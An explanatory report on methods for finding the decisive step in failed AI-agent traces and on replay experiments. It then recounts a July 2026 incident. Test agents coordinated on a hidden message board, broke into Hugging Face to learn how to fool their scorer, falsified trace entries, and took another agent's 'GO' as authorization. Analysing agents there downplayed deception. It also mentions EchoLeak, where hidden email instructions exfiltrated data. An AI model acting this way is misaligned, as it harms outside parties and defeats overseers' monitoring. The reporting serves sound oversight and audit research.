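Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set the task that most later work uses. Take a failed run τ and replace the action at step t with a correct one. Leave the earlier steps as they were and let the later ones adjust. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run with step t corrected, then

step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

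If several steps qualify, the answer is the earliest.

This definition depends on what would have happened if a step had been corrected, but nobody ran the corrected versions. Instead, three experts read 184 failed traces and judged which step was decisive in each. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

Choosing the earliest step is a convention, and it affects which error counts as decisive. Suppose the database agent's migration script skipped 2,000 customers, there was no usable backup, and the agent then deleted the old table without counting rows. Either a correct script or a row count before the deletion would have saved the data. The script came first, so it is the decisive error by this definition.

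*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses another definition for its benchmark, TraceElephant, which looks for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake doesn't count while a later step that was supposed to catch it still can. By that definition, the deletion caused the failure, because until then the missing customers were still in the old table. When two methods pick out different steps, the reason may be that they use different definitions.

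### Scores from 2025 to October 2026

The 184 traces make up a benchmark called Who&When. Of these, 126 have at most ten steps and come from agent teams that a program assembled for each task. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a team of agents that people designed by hand.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the decisive step. In their best method, GPT-4o read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. Averaged over two groups of cases, this method was right 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. Naming the responsible agent was much easier, with 53.5% accuracy.

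Most of the visible problems in a trace result from something earlier, and later methods focus on this difficulty. In one Who&When trace, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. It spends the later steps trying to recover, and those steps look worse than the click.

In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) first have a model write down how the task should go. The model does this without seeing the agent's intermediate steps, so that the agent's false assumptions don't shape the expectation. It then labels how later steps depend on earlier ones. If a step only builds on a corrupted result, the search moves back to the step where the corruption began. If no later step used a mistaken result, the search discards that mistake as a candidate. Finally, the model judges whether correcting each remaining candidate would have made the run succeed.

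In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) present SOAP, a method that uses an open-weight model's activations instead of a written judgement. The model reads the trace, and SOAP scores each step by how far the model's activations depart from patterns common in other failed traces. It then reassigns part of each step's score to the earlier steps that the model drew on most while reading it. This reassignment raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short traces, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the long ones.

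*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model's activations, but trains a small network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful traces to recognise decisive steps.

| Method | Model that reads the trace | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| One step at a time, 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 15.3–25.5% | 7.0–8.8% |
| One step at a time, 2026 (Jin and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0% | 19.0% |
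| FALAT, June 2026 (Rafi and colleagues) | MiniMax 2.5 (short), DeepSeek V3.2 (long) | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| ReCast, October 2026 (Jin and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP, October 2026 (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

Methods have improved since 2025, but the last three rows are too close to rank. The researchers used different models, and SOAP was tested on half of the traces at a time. Each test had only 29 long traces, so one more correct answer would raise the score on them by 3.4 percentage points.

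Scores are much higher on some other benchmarks. ReCast reached 84.1% on AFTraj-2K and 91.4% on Who&When Pro, in each case after training on other traces from the same collection. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the failures in Who&When Pro were created by replaying a run up to some point and injecting one error. Injected errors seem easier to spot than natural ones, since GPT-5.6 Luna found 63.6% of them with no special training. For a long run of an unfamiliar agent, 33% is probably a better estimate of accuracy.

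A method can score well on some sets of traces without reading them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step is right 88% of the time on one set of airline traces and 96% on a set of retail traces, because the step labelled as the cause is nearly always at the end. An accuracy of 90% would therefore be only slightly better than this rule on the airline traces, and worse on the retail traces.

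Newer general-purpose models also often fail to find the labelled step. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 named it in 45.2% of failed runs, and current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, still missed it in about half.

A shortlist of likely steps may be enough for a developer. On TraceElephant's traces from Captain-Agent, the program that assembles teams automatically, ReCast's first choice was right 35.7% of the time, and its top five included the right step 78.0% of the time. But half of those traces have 13 steps or fewer, so five candidates can be a large part of the run.

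### Logging what the agent saw

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the context it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its traces, a developer could not reliably find the decisive step from the outputs alone, so some of the low scores are due more to information missing from the logs than to weak methods.

TraceElephant has 220 failed traces that include the full input to every step. They come from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent, the coding scaffold. Chen and colleagues gave these traces to an agent that could look up any part of them, then repeated the test with parts missing:

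| What the log contained | Correct step |
|---|---|
| Everything | 30% |
| No description of the system and its agents | 23% |
| No inputs | 19% |
| Outputs only | 17% |

They report a 76% relative improvement between the top and bottom rows, an absolute gain of about 13 percentage points. Still, the inputs matter more than anything else they removed. With outputs alone, an investigator can see that one agent wrote after another, but not what information the second agent had at the time. Many logs of deployed agents have the same gap because the default fields leave out the messages.

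The task was hard even with complete logs. Mistakes early in a run were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's traces, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third and 52% when it was in the last third. The human labels are also uncertain. Before the annotators discussed their differences, their agreement score on the decisive step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

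Chen and colleagues also let the investigating agent check its guess by rerunning the system from the suspected step. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of six traces out of 220.

### Questions about actions that did not fail

An auditor may want to know why an agent took a successful action, such as issuing a refund or cancelling a booking. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected over 1,300 traces of completed tasks, unsafe actions and refusals, and labelled one primary source for each.

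Tracing an action to a single source is often not enough, because different parts of the action come from different places. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. If an auditor asks which policy the cancellation is based on, the source is a rule in the agent's instructions that depends on the number of passengers, but if the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, it is the customer's request.

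Their benchmark, published in September 2026, therefore attaches a question to each action. It has 1,396 questions of four kinds: which policy an action was based on, where a value in it came from, how a failure spread, and what led to unsafe behaviour. Each question has one labelled source, plus any intermediate steps that carried the information forward.

Liu and colleagues wanted a method that works when an auditor has no access to the model that acted. Three small open-weight models read the history instead. For each question, a template describes an alternative action without the part in question, such as proceeding without that reservation number. The method measures how sensitive each small model's preference for the real action over the alternative is to every token in the history. It then gives more weight to tokens related to the question:

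score = a × exp(R / c)

Here a is the sensitivity, R is the token's similarity to the question, and c is a constant that sets how much the similarity counts. The method adds up the scores within each part of the history, adjusts for length, and ranks the parts. If all three models rank the same part first, the method returns that part. Otherwise, a larger model chooses among their top candidates.

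On 1,041 questions held back for testing, this system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model that read the whole trace, a difference of about 43 questions. It was also about 30% faster than the fastest frontier model.

The method identifies a place in the visible history. Liu and colleagues state that this is "distinct from causal attribution over the acting model's internal computation". The sensitivities come from three small models, not from the acting model. An auditor could use the method to find where a rule or a number entered the conversation, but not to establish that the agent cancelled the booking because of the rule.

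For the database agent, a good question for such a system is where the name of the deleted table came from. The question of why the agent didn't check first fits none of the four kinds well, because it is about a missing step. If the scaffold removed the instruction to check when it shortened the context, there is nothing in the history the agent saw for the system to point to.

### Changing one thing and running again

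Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that claiming an agent did something *because of* its history requires evidence from an experiment, or from a method validated against such experiments. These experiments are still rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent from there, and the other found three.

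For the database agent, a *replay* would go as follows:

1. Restore the database, the files and the agent's context to the moment just after the migration.
2. Let the agent continue from there many times with nothing changed.
3. Restore the same moment, change one thing, and let the agent continue just as many times.
4. Compare how often each group deletes the table before checking.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats an agent's run as a causal model. Each action is a random draw that depends on the context, and each tool result depends on the action. The experimenter sets one action or tool result, and the agent makes all its later decisions again. Because those decisions are random, replays of the same change can end differently, so estimating the distribution of outcomes takes many runs.

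*Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies agents that search for documents. It deletes one of the ten documents in a list of search results, keeps everything in the log before that point, and reruns the agent from there.

A replay tests different causes depending on what the developer changes. Replacing the delete command with a row count tests whether the early deletion caused the data loss. Removing the notice that the old table could now be dropped tests whether the notice caused the early deletion, so a developer who wants to know why the agent chose that order needs this second experiment.

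A replay can also change the agent's environment while keeping the agent the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment, ChainSWE, in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in one project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when they had to build on inherited code.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer replays the database job 100 times unchanged and 100 times without the notice. A replay fails if the agent deletes the old table before counting the rows. The failure rate is 80% with the notice and 30% without it, a difference of 50 percentage points.

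Another 200 replays would give a slightly different result, so the developer needs a margin of error. For two groups of n runs with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.16/100 + 0.21/100) ≈ 0.12

The notice therefore raises the failure rate by 50 percentage points, give or take about 12. With ten runs in each group and the same rates, the margin would be roughly 38 points, so the size of the effect would be largely uncertain. Halving the margin requires four times as many runs.

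The unchanged replays are essential because, in this example, the agent checks first in 20 of 100 replays even with the notice in place. A developer who removed the notice, reran the agent once and saw it check first would have learned very little about the notice's effect.

The 50-point difference is the notice's average effect, but the developer also wants to know whether the notice caused the failure in the original run. Each of the 100 unchanged replays can be paired with an imagined run that has the same luck but no notice. Of these imagined runs, 30 would fail and 70 would succeed, so between 50 and 70 of the 80 failures would not have happened without the notice. Ignoring sampling error, the chance that the notice made the difference in the original run is therefore between 62.5% and 87.5%. More replays would make these two limits more precise but would not close the gap between them.

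### Repairing 62 failed runs

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to score models that diagnose other agents' failures. The agents handled refunds, recalls and stock corrections in the simulated back office of an online shop. A diagnosing model read a failed run, chose a step and wrote one replacement action. The software restored the state before that step, executed the replacement and ran five continuations with the original agent. It also ran five continuations with the agent's own action at that step. The score was the difference between the two success rates.

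The 62 failures came from agents that had failed the same task repeatedly, so the results concern persistent mistakes more than bad luck. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). No difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this comparison group, a diagnosing model would have got credit for those recoveries. Researchers have to measure this rate in each setting because it varies a lot. In another dataset they cite, unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures.

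One item shows that more than one answer can be right. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and after 44 steps the run failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Two others had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none with the original step. Another changed a refund at step 42, and no continuation succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund.

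With only five runs per group, the individual rates are rough. But the new email and the order lookup, which are nine steps apart, both appear to have repaired the run. Canale and Soulis note that an effective repair need not be the earliest cause.

Agreement between models is an imperfect guide too. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of the runs, more often than any other model, but it came eighth at repairing them. A model that can explain a failure also may not be able to prevent it. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it had read the whole failed run, but by 30.6 points when it monitored the same runs live and could replace one action just before an irreversible step.

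### Restoring the state

The back office in ReplayRCA was built for replay. Its software re-executes every recorded action and confirms that every result is identical before it changes anything. Most agents work in environments that are harder to replay. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, notes that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services make it impossible to rebuild a situation from the text of the trace. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sent emails and deleted files as examples of actions that prevent repeated reruns. To replay the database job, the developer would need a copy of the database from 14:02 and a safe place to delete tables a hundred times.

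Restored copies of a run can agree with one another and still differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls would fail. When the researchers saved that position too, all the copies matched the original.

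To detect the problem, an experimenter has to continue a restored copy with nothing changed and compare it with the original run. Comparing copies with one another would not have revealed it, nor would comparing only the final results of the task, which were the same in all 24 cases. It is unknown whether such discrepancies would change the behaviour of an actual model.

### Models that change or disappear

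A replay also requires the same model that produced the original trace. If the provider has retired that model, the developer can only test a successor, which may behave differently. Comparing replays with and without the notice would then show only how the notice affects the successor. Open-weight models avoid this problem as long as someone keeps a copy, which is partly why two-thirds of the ReplayRCA failures come from them.

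When a model runs on a provider's servers, the same input can give different outputs, so the developer may be unable to reproduce a run exactly even while the model is still available. Pakhomov and Nijkamp address this by comparing rates over many runs and showing that unchanged replays behave like the original system within a margin chosen in advance. Encrypted reasoning complicates this further, because some edits force the developer to discard it.

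### Several sufficient causes

Replays that change one thing at a time can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same result. Suppose the notice and the missing instruction to check would each be enough to make the agent delete the table early. With both present, the failure rate is 80%. It stays at 80% if the developer only removes the notice or only restores the instruction, so either experiment alone would suggest that the factor it changed is harmless. If the developer does both, the rate might fall to 10%.

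Four groups of replays would reveal this pattern, but only if the developer suspects both factors. For steps, Rafi and colleagues define the target as the smallest *set* of steps whose correction would rescue the run, although they concentrate on cases where one step is enough. A brute-force search of just the pairs in a 50-step run would take 122,500 replays, at 100 for each of the 1,225 pairs. In ReplayRCA, the models tried single-action repairs but could not fix five of the 62 failures, some of which may have needed more than one correction.

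### Edits the model would never have produced

An edit can change more than the experimenter intended. If the developer replaces the agent's reasoning with a paragraph about the catastrophic danger of unchecked deletions, the agent will probably check the rows. That would show that a dramatic warning works, but not that the original run failed because it lacked one.

Models also react to where a statement seems to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented the same wrong claims either as the model's own thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The model was 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a claim explicitly when it was not presented as the model's own thought. A developer who changes the agent's reasoning, or moves a line from a tool's output into the instructions, may therefore be measuring the effect of changing the statement's apparent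 source.

Editing the context can also mean that it no longer matches the database. If the developer erases the deletion from the context but leaves the table deleted, the agent's next query will fail with no record in the context of why, and its reaction will be weak evidence about the original run.

The developer can reduce these problems by keeping edits small and natural. To test the notice, one group of replays could have a neutral line of the same length in its place, to see whether any change at that point affects the agent. To test the deletion, the developer can replace it with any of the checking commands from the 20 unchanged replays, out of 100, in which the agent chose to check first.

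## How did investigators explain what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of their actions made little sense from the outside. Investigators trying to explain them could not replay the events because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model. They relied mostly on the agents' traces and raw written reasoning.

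The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task specifies a software flaw that the agent must use to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but on 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board.

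According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents developed a method within four hours that produced the flag for any task. They could have submitted their flags and stopped, but they kept working and began breaking into Hugging Face about two days later. About 700 agents joined the attack before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

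### Why break in with the answers in hand?

OpenAI (2026) gave the first public explanation on 21 July, when it announced that its models were responsible. It described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had broken in to take test solutions from Hugging Face's database. The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated this account in an article about METR's call for independent investigations of such incidents.

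Wanting answers could explain why a stuck agent would attack a site that might hold them, but not why these agents broke in instead of submitting the flags they already had.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a different reason. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check each trace to see how the agent got its flag. A flag obtained without the named flaw would then count as a failure. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the investigators as saying that nearly all of the agents' effort went into making their flags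 look legitimate.

This would also explain the order of events. A run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so an agent that expected the scorer to reject its flag had to deal with the scorer before submitting it.

The belief was understandable but wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. According to METR, the agents' instructions told them to use only the named flaw and claimed that any other approach would fail. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt, so outsiders can't judge how much of the belief came from the instructions and how much from the paper.

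### The reasons agents wrote down

The investigators had an AI model read the traces of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, on the morning of 11 July. The model labelled every reason for joining that it found in each agent's reasoning.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' traces | 89 |
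| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model assigned each agent between three and four reasons on average. At least 86 agents had both of the two most common reasons, so these counts can't show which explanation is right. When the model had to choose one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or traces for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

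The two main reasons are also hard to separate. An agent that looked for another agent's trace may have been looking for a solution or for clues about the scorer. Even if it was looking for a solution, it may have been looking for one that used the named flaw, which it would need only if it expected the scorer to check that the flaw was used.

The sample largely leaves out the agents that started the attack, whose reasons were vaguer. The search for Hugging Face credentials began after one agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test and thought it might be useful. An agent that later coordinated much of the attack hoped to find earlier agents' logs for its task and reasoned that "logs could have novel exploration". METR says agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

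### What agents gave up

The agents' behaviour also supports the explanation. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they thought the scorer would disqualify any agent whose trace showed the flag too early. They called agents that had already seen their flag "poisoned". Avoiding the right answer makes sense only if the agents expected the scorer to check how they got it.

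Other agents ended their runs early, or risked breaking them, so that the rest could learn about the scorer. One had a very large budget left but had already seen its flag. After pressure from other agents, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Most of the activity on the message board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack was also about ways to fool the evaluation. An agent could write down a false reason for its actions, but it is much less likely that hundreds of agents would spend two days acting in line with a belief that didn't influence them.

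The belief helps explain why agents didn't simply submit their flags, but it doesn't fully explain the timing of the attack. Agents had held it since 9 July, and most did not attack Hugging Face until the 11th. That morning, one agent showed that a way in worked, and the share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. News of the way in therefore helps explain why so many attacked when they did.

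Some agents also seem to have treated messages from other agents as permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and continued.

### OpenAI's revised account

By 26 August, OpenAI had accepted much of this explanation. Its blog post says that many agents had found the correct flag days earlier but kept attacking Hugging Face because of how they reasoned about the scorer. The post still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, also says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

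The technical report also has evidence that depends less on what agents wrote. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever answered correctly, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. If that figure counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason longer were also more likely to use the board.

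OpenAI set both the tasks and the reasoning budgets, so the agents' motives can't have affected which agents got hard tasks or large budgets. That makes these patterns fairly convincing evidence that hard tasks and long runs contributed to the agents' behaviour. The 93% figure may still overstate the effect, because an agent with a solvable task could finish and leave before it had anything to discuss.

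OpenAI also looked for causes in training. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. That could explain why the agents were inclined to cheat and cooperate, but not why they chose Hugging Face.

### 1,300 traces in six days

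The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 traces with raw written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They analysed this material using roughly $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free.

At first, OpenAI gave the investigators only about 80 traces and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the investigators sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the agents behind only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the traces covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

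For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 traces, some of which the investigators already had. This time, it had searched for any agent that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. METR concludes that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators had taken the word "PHASEONE" in many messages to mean a stage of a joint project. From the extra traces, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that handed out hundreds of assignments to others. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have missed much of the reason agents worked on what they did.

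The investigators had to reconstruct the order of events, because the traces recorded only when each run started and ended. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, most of these tests came from parts of the traces with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Claims about which agent did something first are therefore less certain than the overall sequence.

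### An analyst that made excuses

Nobody could read this much text in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. METR calls them "often-unreliable". One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of traces.

A subtler problem was that the analysing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysing agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

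The investigators asked a second analysing agent to review the case. It suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying. It argued that other agents on the message board had approved the change and that, as far as the agent knew, the project's owner might have too. METR found no evidence that either analysing agent had lied or deliberately played down the deception.

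GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the activity. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deliberately misleading analysis by the model. Even without any intent to mislead, if the model tended to accept agents' stated reasons, the table of reasons shows little more than what the agents said about their motives. The evidence from timing and from agents' sacrifices is less vulnerable to this bias, although the investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to find many of the examples.

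### Falsified records

The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the examined traces. The true share may be higher, because the automated search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a successful falsification might be undetectable.

OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But METR found false entries in the traces OpenAI provided, and guessed that a scorer checking how agents got their flags would have read the same kind of trace. OpenAI's statement and METR's finding can both be right only if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from those traces.

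The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer, which helped investigators find where the traces were false. The investigators also looked for signs that agents planned to manipulate their written reasoning and found none.

METR isn't sure why the agents hid their actions but not their reasoning. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning, so the agents may not have learned to expect a scorer to read it. If so, investigators might not get such candid reasoning from a model trained differently.

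### Experiments nobody could run

The investigators could not run the obvious test of this explanation, a replay in which agents learn before the attack that the scorer checks only the flag. OpenAI had built the model behind about 95% of the activity only for internal research, and deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. According to OpenAI, its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could have run the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the internal model might have reacted differently.

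OpenAI ran one related experiment, which measured how often a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions from OpenAI's public products. This is good evidence that the agents' setup affected their behavior. But the experiment changed the scaffold and the instructions together, so it can't separate their effects, and it didn't test the belief about the scorer.

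The investigators also don't know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Nor did they study closely what agents did when they finally had to submit their flags. If an agent had submitted its flag without trying to disguise where the flag came from, that would have cast doubt on how strongly the agent held the belief.

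### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. It agreed on seven questions with the investigators and limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. These limits excluded the first message boards, which agents had created during training in May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

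Critics argued that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. OpenAI controlled the data, the scope and the redactions, and it could choose not to invite the same investigators back after the next incident. Some said the investigators should have refused to take part, or at least objected publicly, when they could not examine how the agents began cooperating. Others praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the restrictions.

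METR's report acknowledges that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They say that they took no payment, that OpenAI invited them back twice when they reported gaps in the data, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so.

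The investigators' finding about the agents' motive contradicted OpenAI's first public account and was no more flattering to its models, which is some evidence in the investigators' favour. But readers can check only a small part of the evidence behind the finding. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty, and they had to paraphrase others.

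## What can an audit of a multi-step agent establish?

An auditor checks an agent's work against evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. The auditor may examine one run after something went wrong, or sample many runs before a company gives the agent more responsibility. A good log usually shows what the agent did and whether it followed the rules. Establishing why it acted as it did takes further evidence, and no log of past runs can establish what it would do in a new situation.

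### Six questions about one deletion

The table applies an auditor's questions to the run in which the database agent deleted the old table too early.

| Question | Evidence needed | Answer for the database job |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Tool calls with their arguments and results, preferably matched with a record the agent can't edit | It deleted the old table at 14:02 and counted the new table's rows at 14:03 |
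| Was the action permitted? | The permissions and instructions in force at that moment, and who set them | The agent's account could delete tables, but its instructions required a check first |
| Did it keep the required order? | The ordering constraints and the sequence of events | No, because the deletion came before the check |
| What information did the action rest on? | The complete input the model received at that step, and a way to tell which parts mattered | Unknown, because the log cut off the migration output and has no copy of the shortened context |
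| What caused the action? | Replays with one thing changed, compared with unchanged replays | Unknown until someone runs them |
| What would the agent do in other circumstances? | Tests of the same model and scaffold in many different situations | Unknown, because one run says little about others |

The question about permission has two answers, one about the agent's technical access and one about its instructions. *Agentic AI as Evidence*, by the consulting firm Secretariat, advises investigators to also ask who configured the agent's authority and what data it could access at the time. If someone gave the database agent an administrator's account to save time, the auditor has found a problem that affects every later run.

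Secretariat also compares agents with employees, saying that both leave records of what they were authorised to do, what they did and what information they relied on. The last part is overstated, because a complete log shows what information the model received, and much of it may have made no difference to the action.

Sampling can partly answer the last question. Suppose the auditor picks 300 migrations at random and finds no early deletion. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the rate is probably below 1%. A company that runs 10,000 migrations a year could still have nearly 100 early deletions. The estimate also covers only migrations like those in the sample. If none of the 300 ended with a notice that the old table could be dropped, the auditor has learned nothing about how the agent reacts to one.

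### Do auditors need to know the reasons?

One position is that an audit only needs to check rules, permissions and outcomes. The scaffold can block early deletions even if no one knows why the agent attempts them, and a customer whose records disappeared needs them back whatever the cause. Evidence about reasons is also the weakest an auditor has, since agents' own accounts are unreliable and the best methods for finding the decisive step in a long trace are wrong about two-thirds of the time.

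The opposing position is that without knowing an agent's reasons, nobody can tell an accident from a disposition that will recur. An agent that deletes something earlier than expected in one run might do so once in a thousand runs or at every opportunity.

Repeated runs can distinguish a fluke from a recurring mistake, even when nobody knows the reason for it. In the hypothetical database job, the agent deleted the table too early in 80 of 100 unchanged replays, which rules out a fluke. An auditor needs enough runs, however. If the agent never repeats the mistake in 20 replays, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

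Counting is much less help with where the tendency will appear next. The three candidate causes of the early deletion lead to different predictions:

- If the notice in the migration output caused it, other tools with similar notices are a risk, and the developer can change the output.
- If the model learned from training scripts that deletion follows migration, the risk covers any job with that pattern, and rewording one tool's output won't remove it.
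- If the scaffold cut the instruction to check when it shortened the context, any instruction in any long job could disappear in the same way.

Rules alone are least adequate when the scaffold is losing instructions. A rule that blocks early deletions would make the audit results look perfect, but the scaffold would still lose instructions about payments or private data that no rule covers.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, raises the same difficulty in a real product. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public information doesn't show whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Copilot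 broke the same rule in either case, but training a model to recognise planted commands would help only in the first. Outsiders who don't know which case it was can't judge whether the fix is adequate.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports each position. The cheating agents would have passed an outcome check, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. A permissions check would have shown that the attack was a violation without any inquiry into motive, but the motive matters for prevention. If the agents mainly wanted solutions, a developer would try to put solutions out of reach. If they were mainly guarding against a scorer that inspected their traces, as METR concluded, the developer would also need to examine what the instructions led them to believe about scoring.

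An untested reason is still not useful, and even the company that trained a model may struggle to find the cause of its behavior. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the flattery.

Rules and reliable records are enough to establish that an agent committed a violation. They are also enough to prevent a violation if a rule can describe it and the scaffold can block it. But to judge whether a repair will work in new situations, or whether the agent is ready for a different job, the auditor needs an experiment to establish why the agent acted as it did.

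### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, and four of its articles are relevant to audits. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, which uses it.

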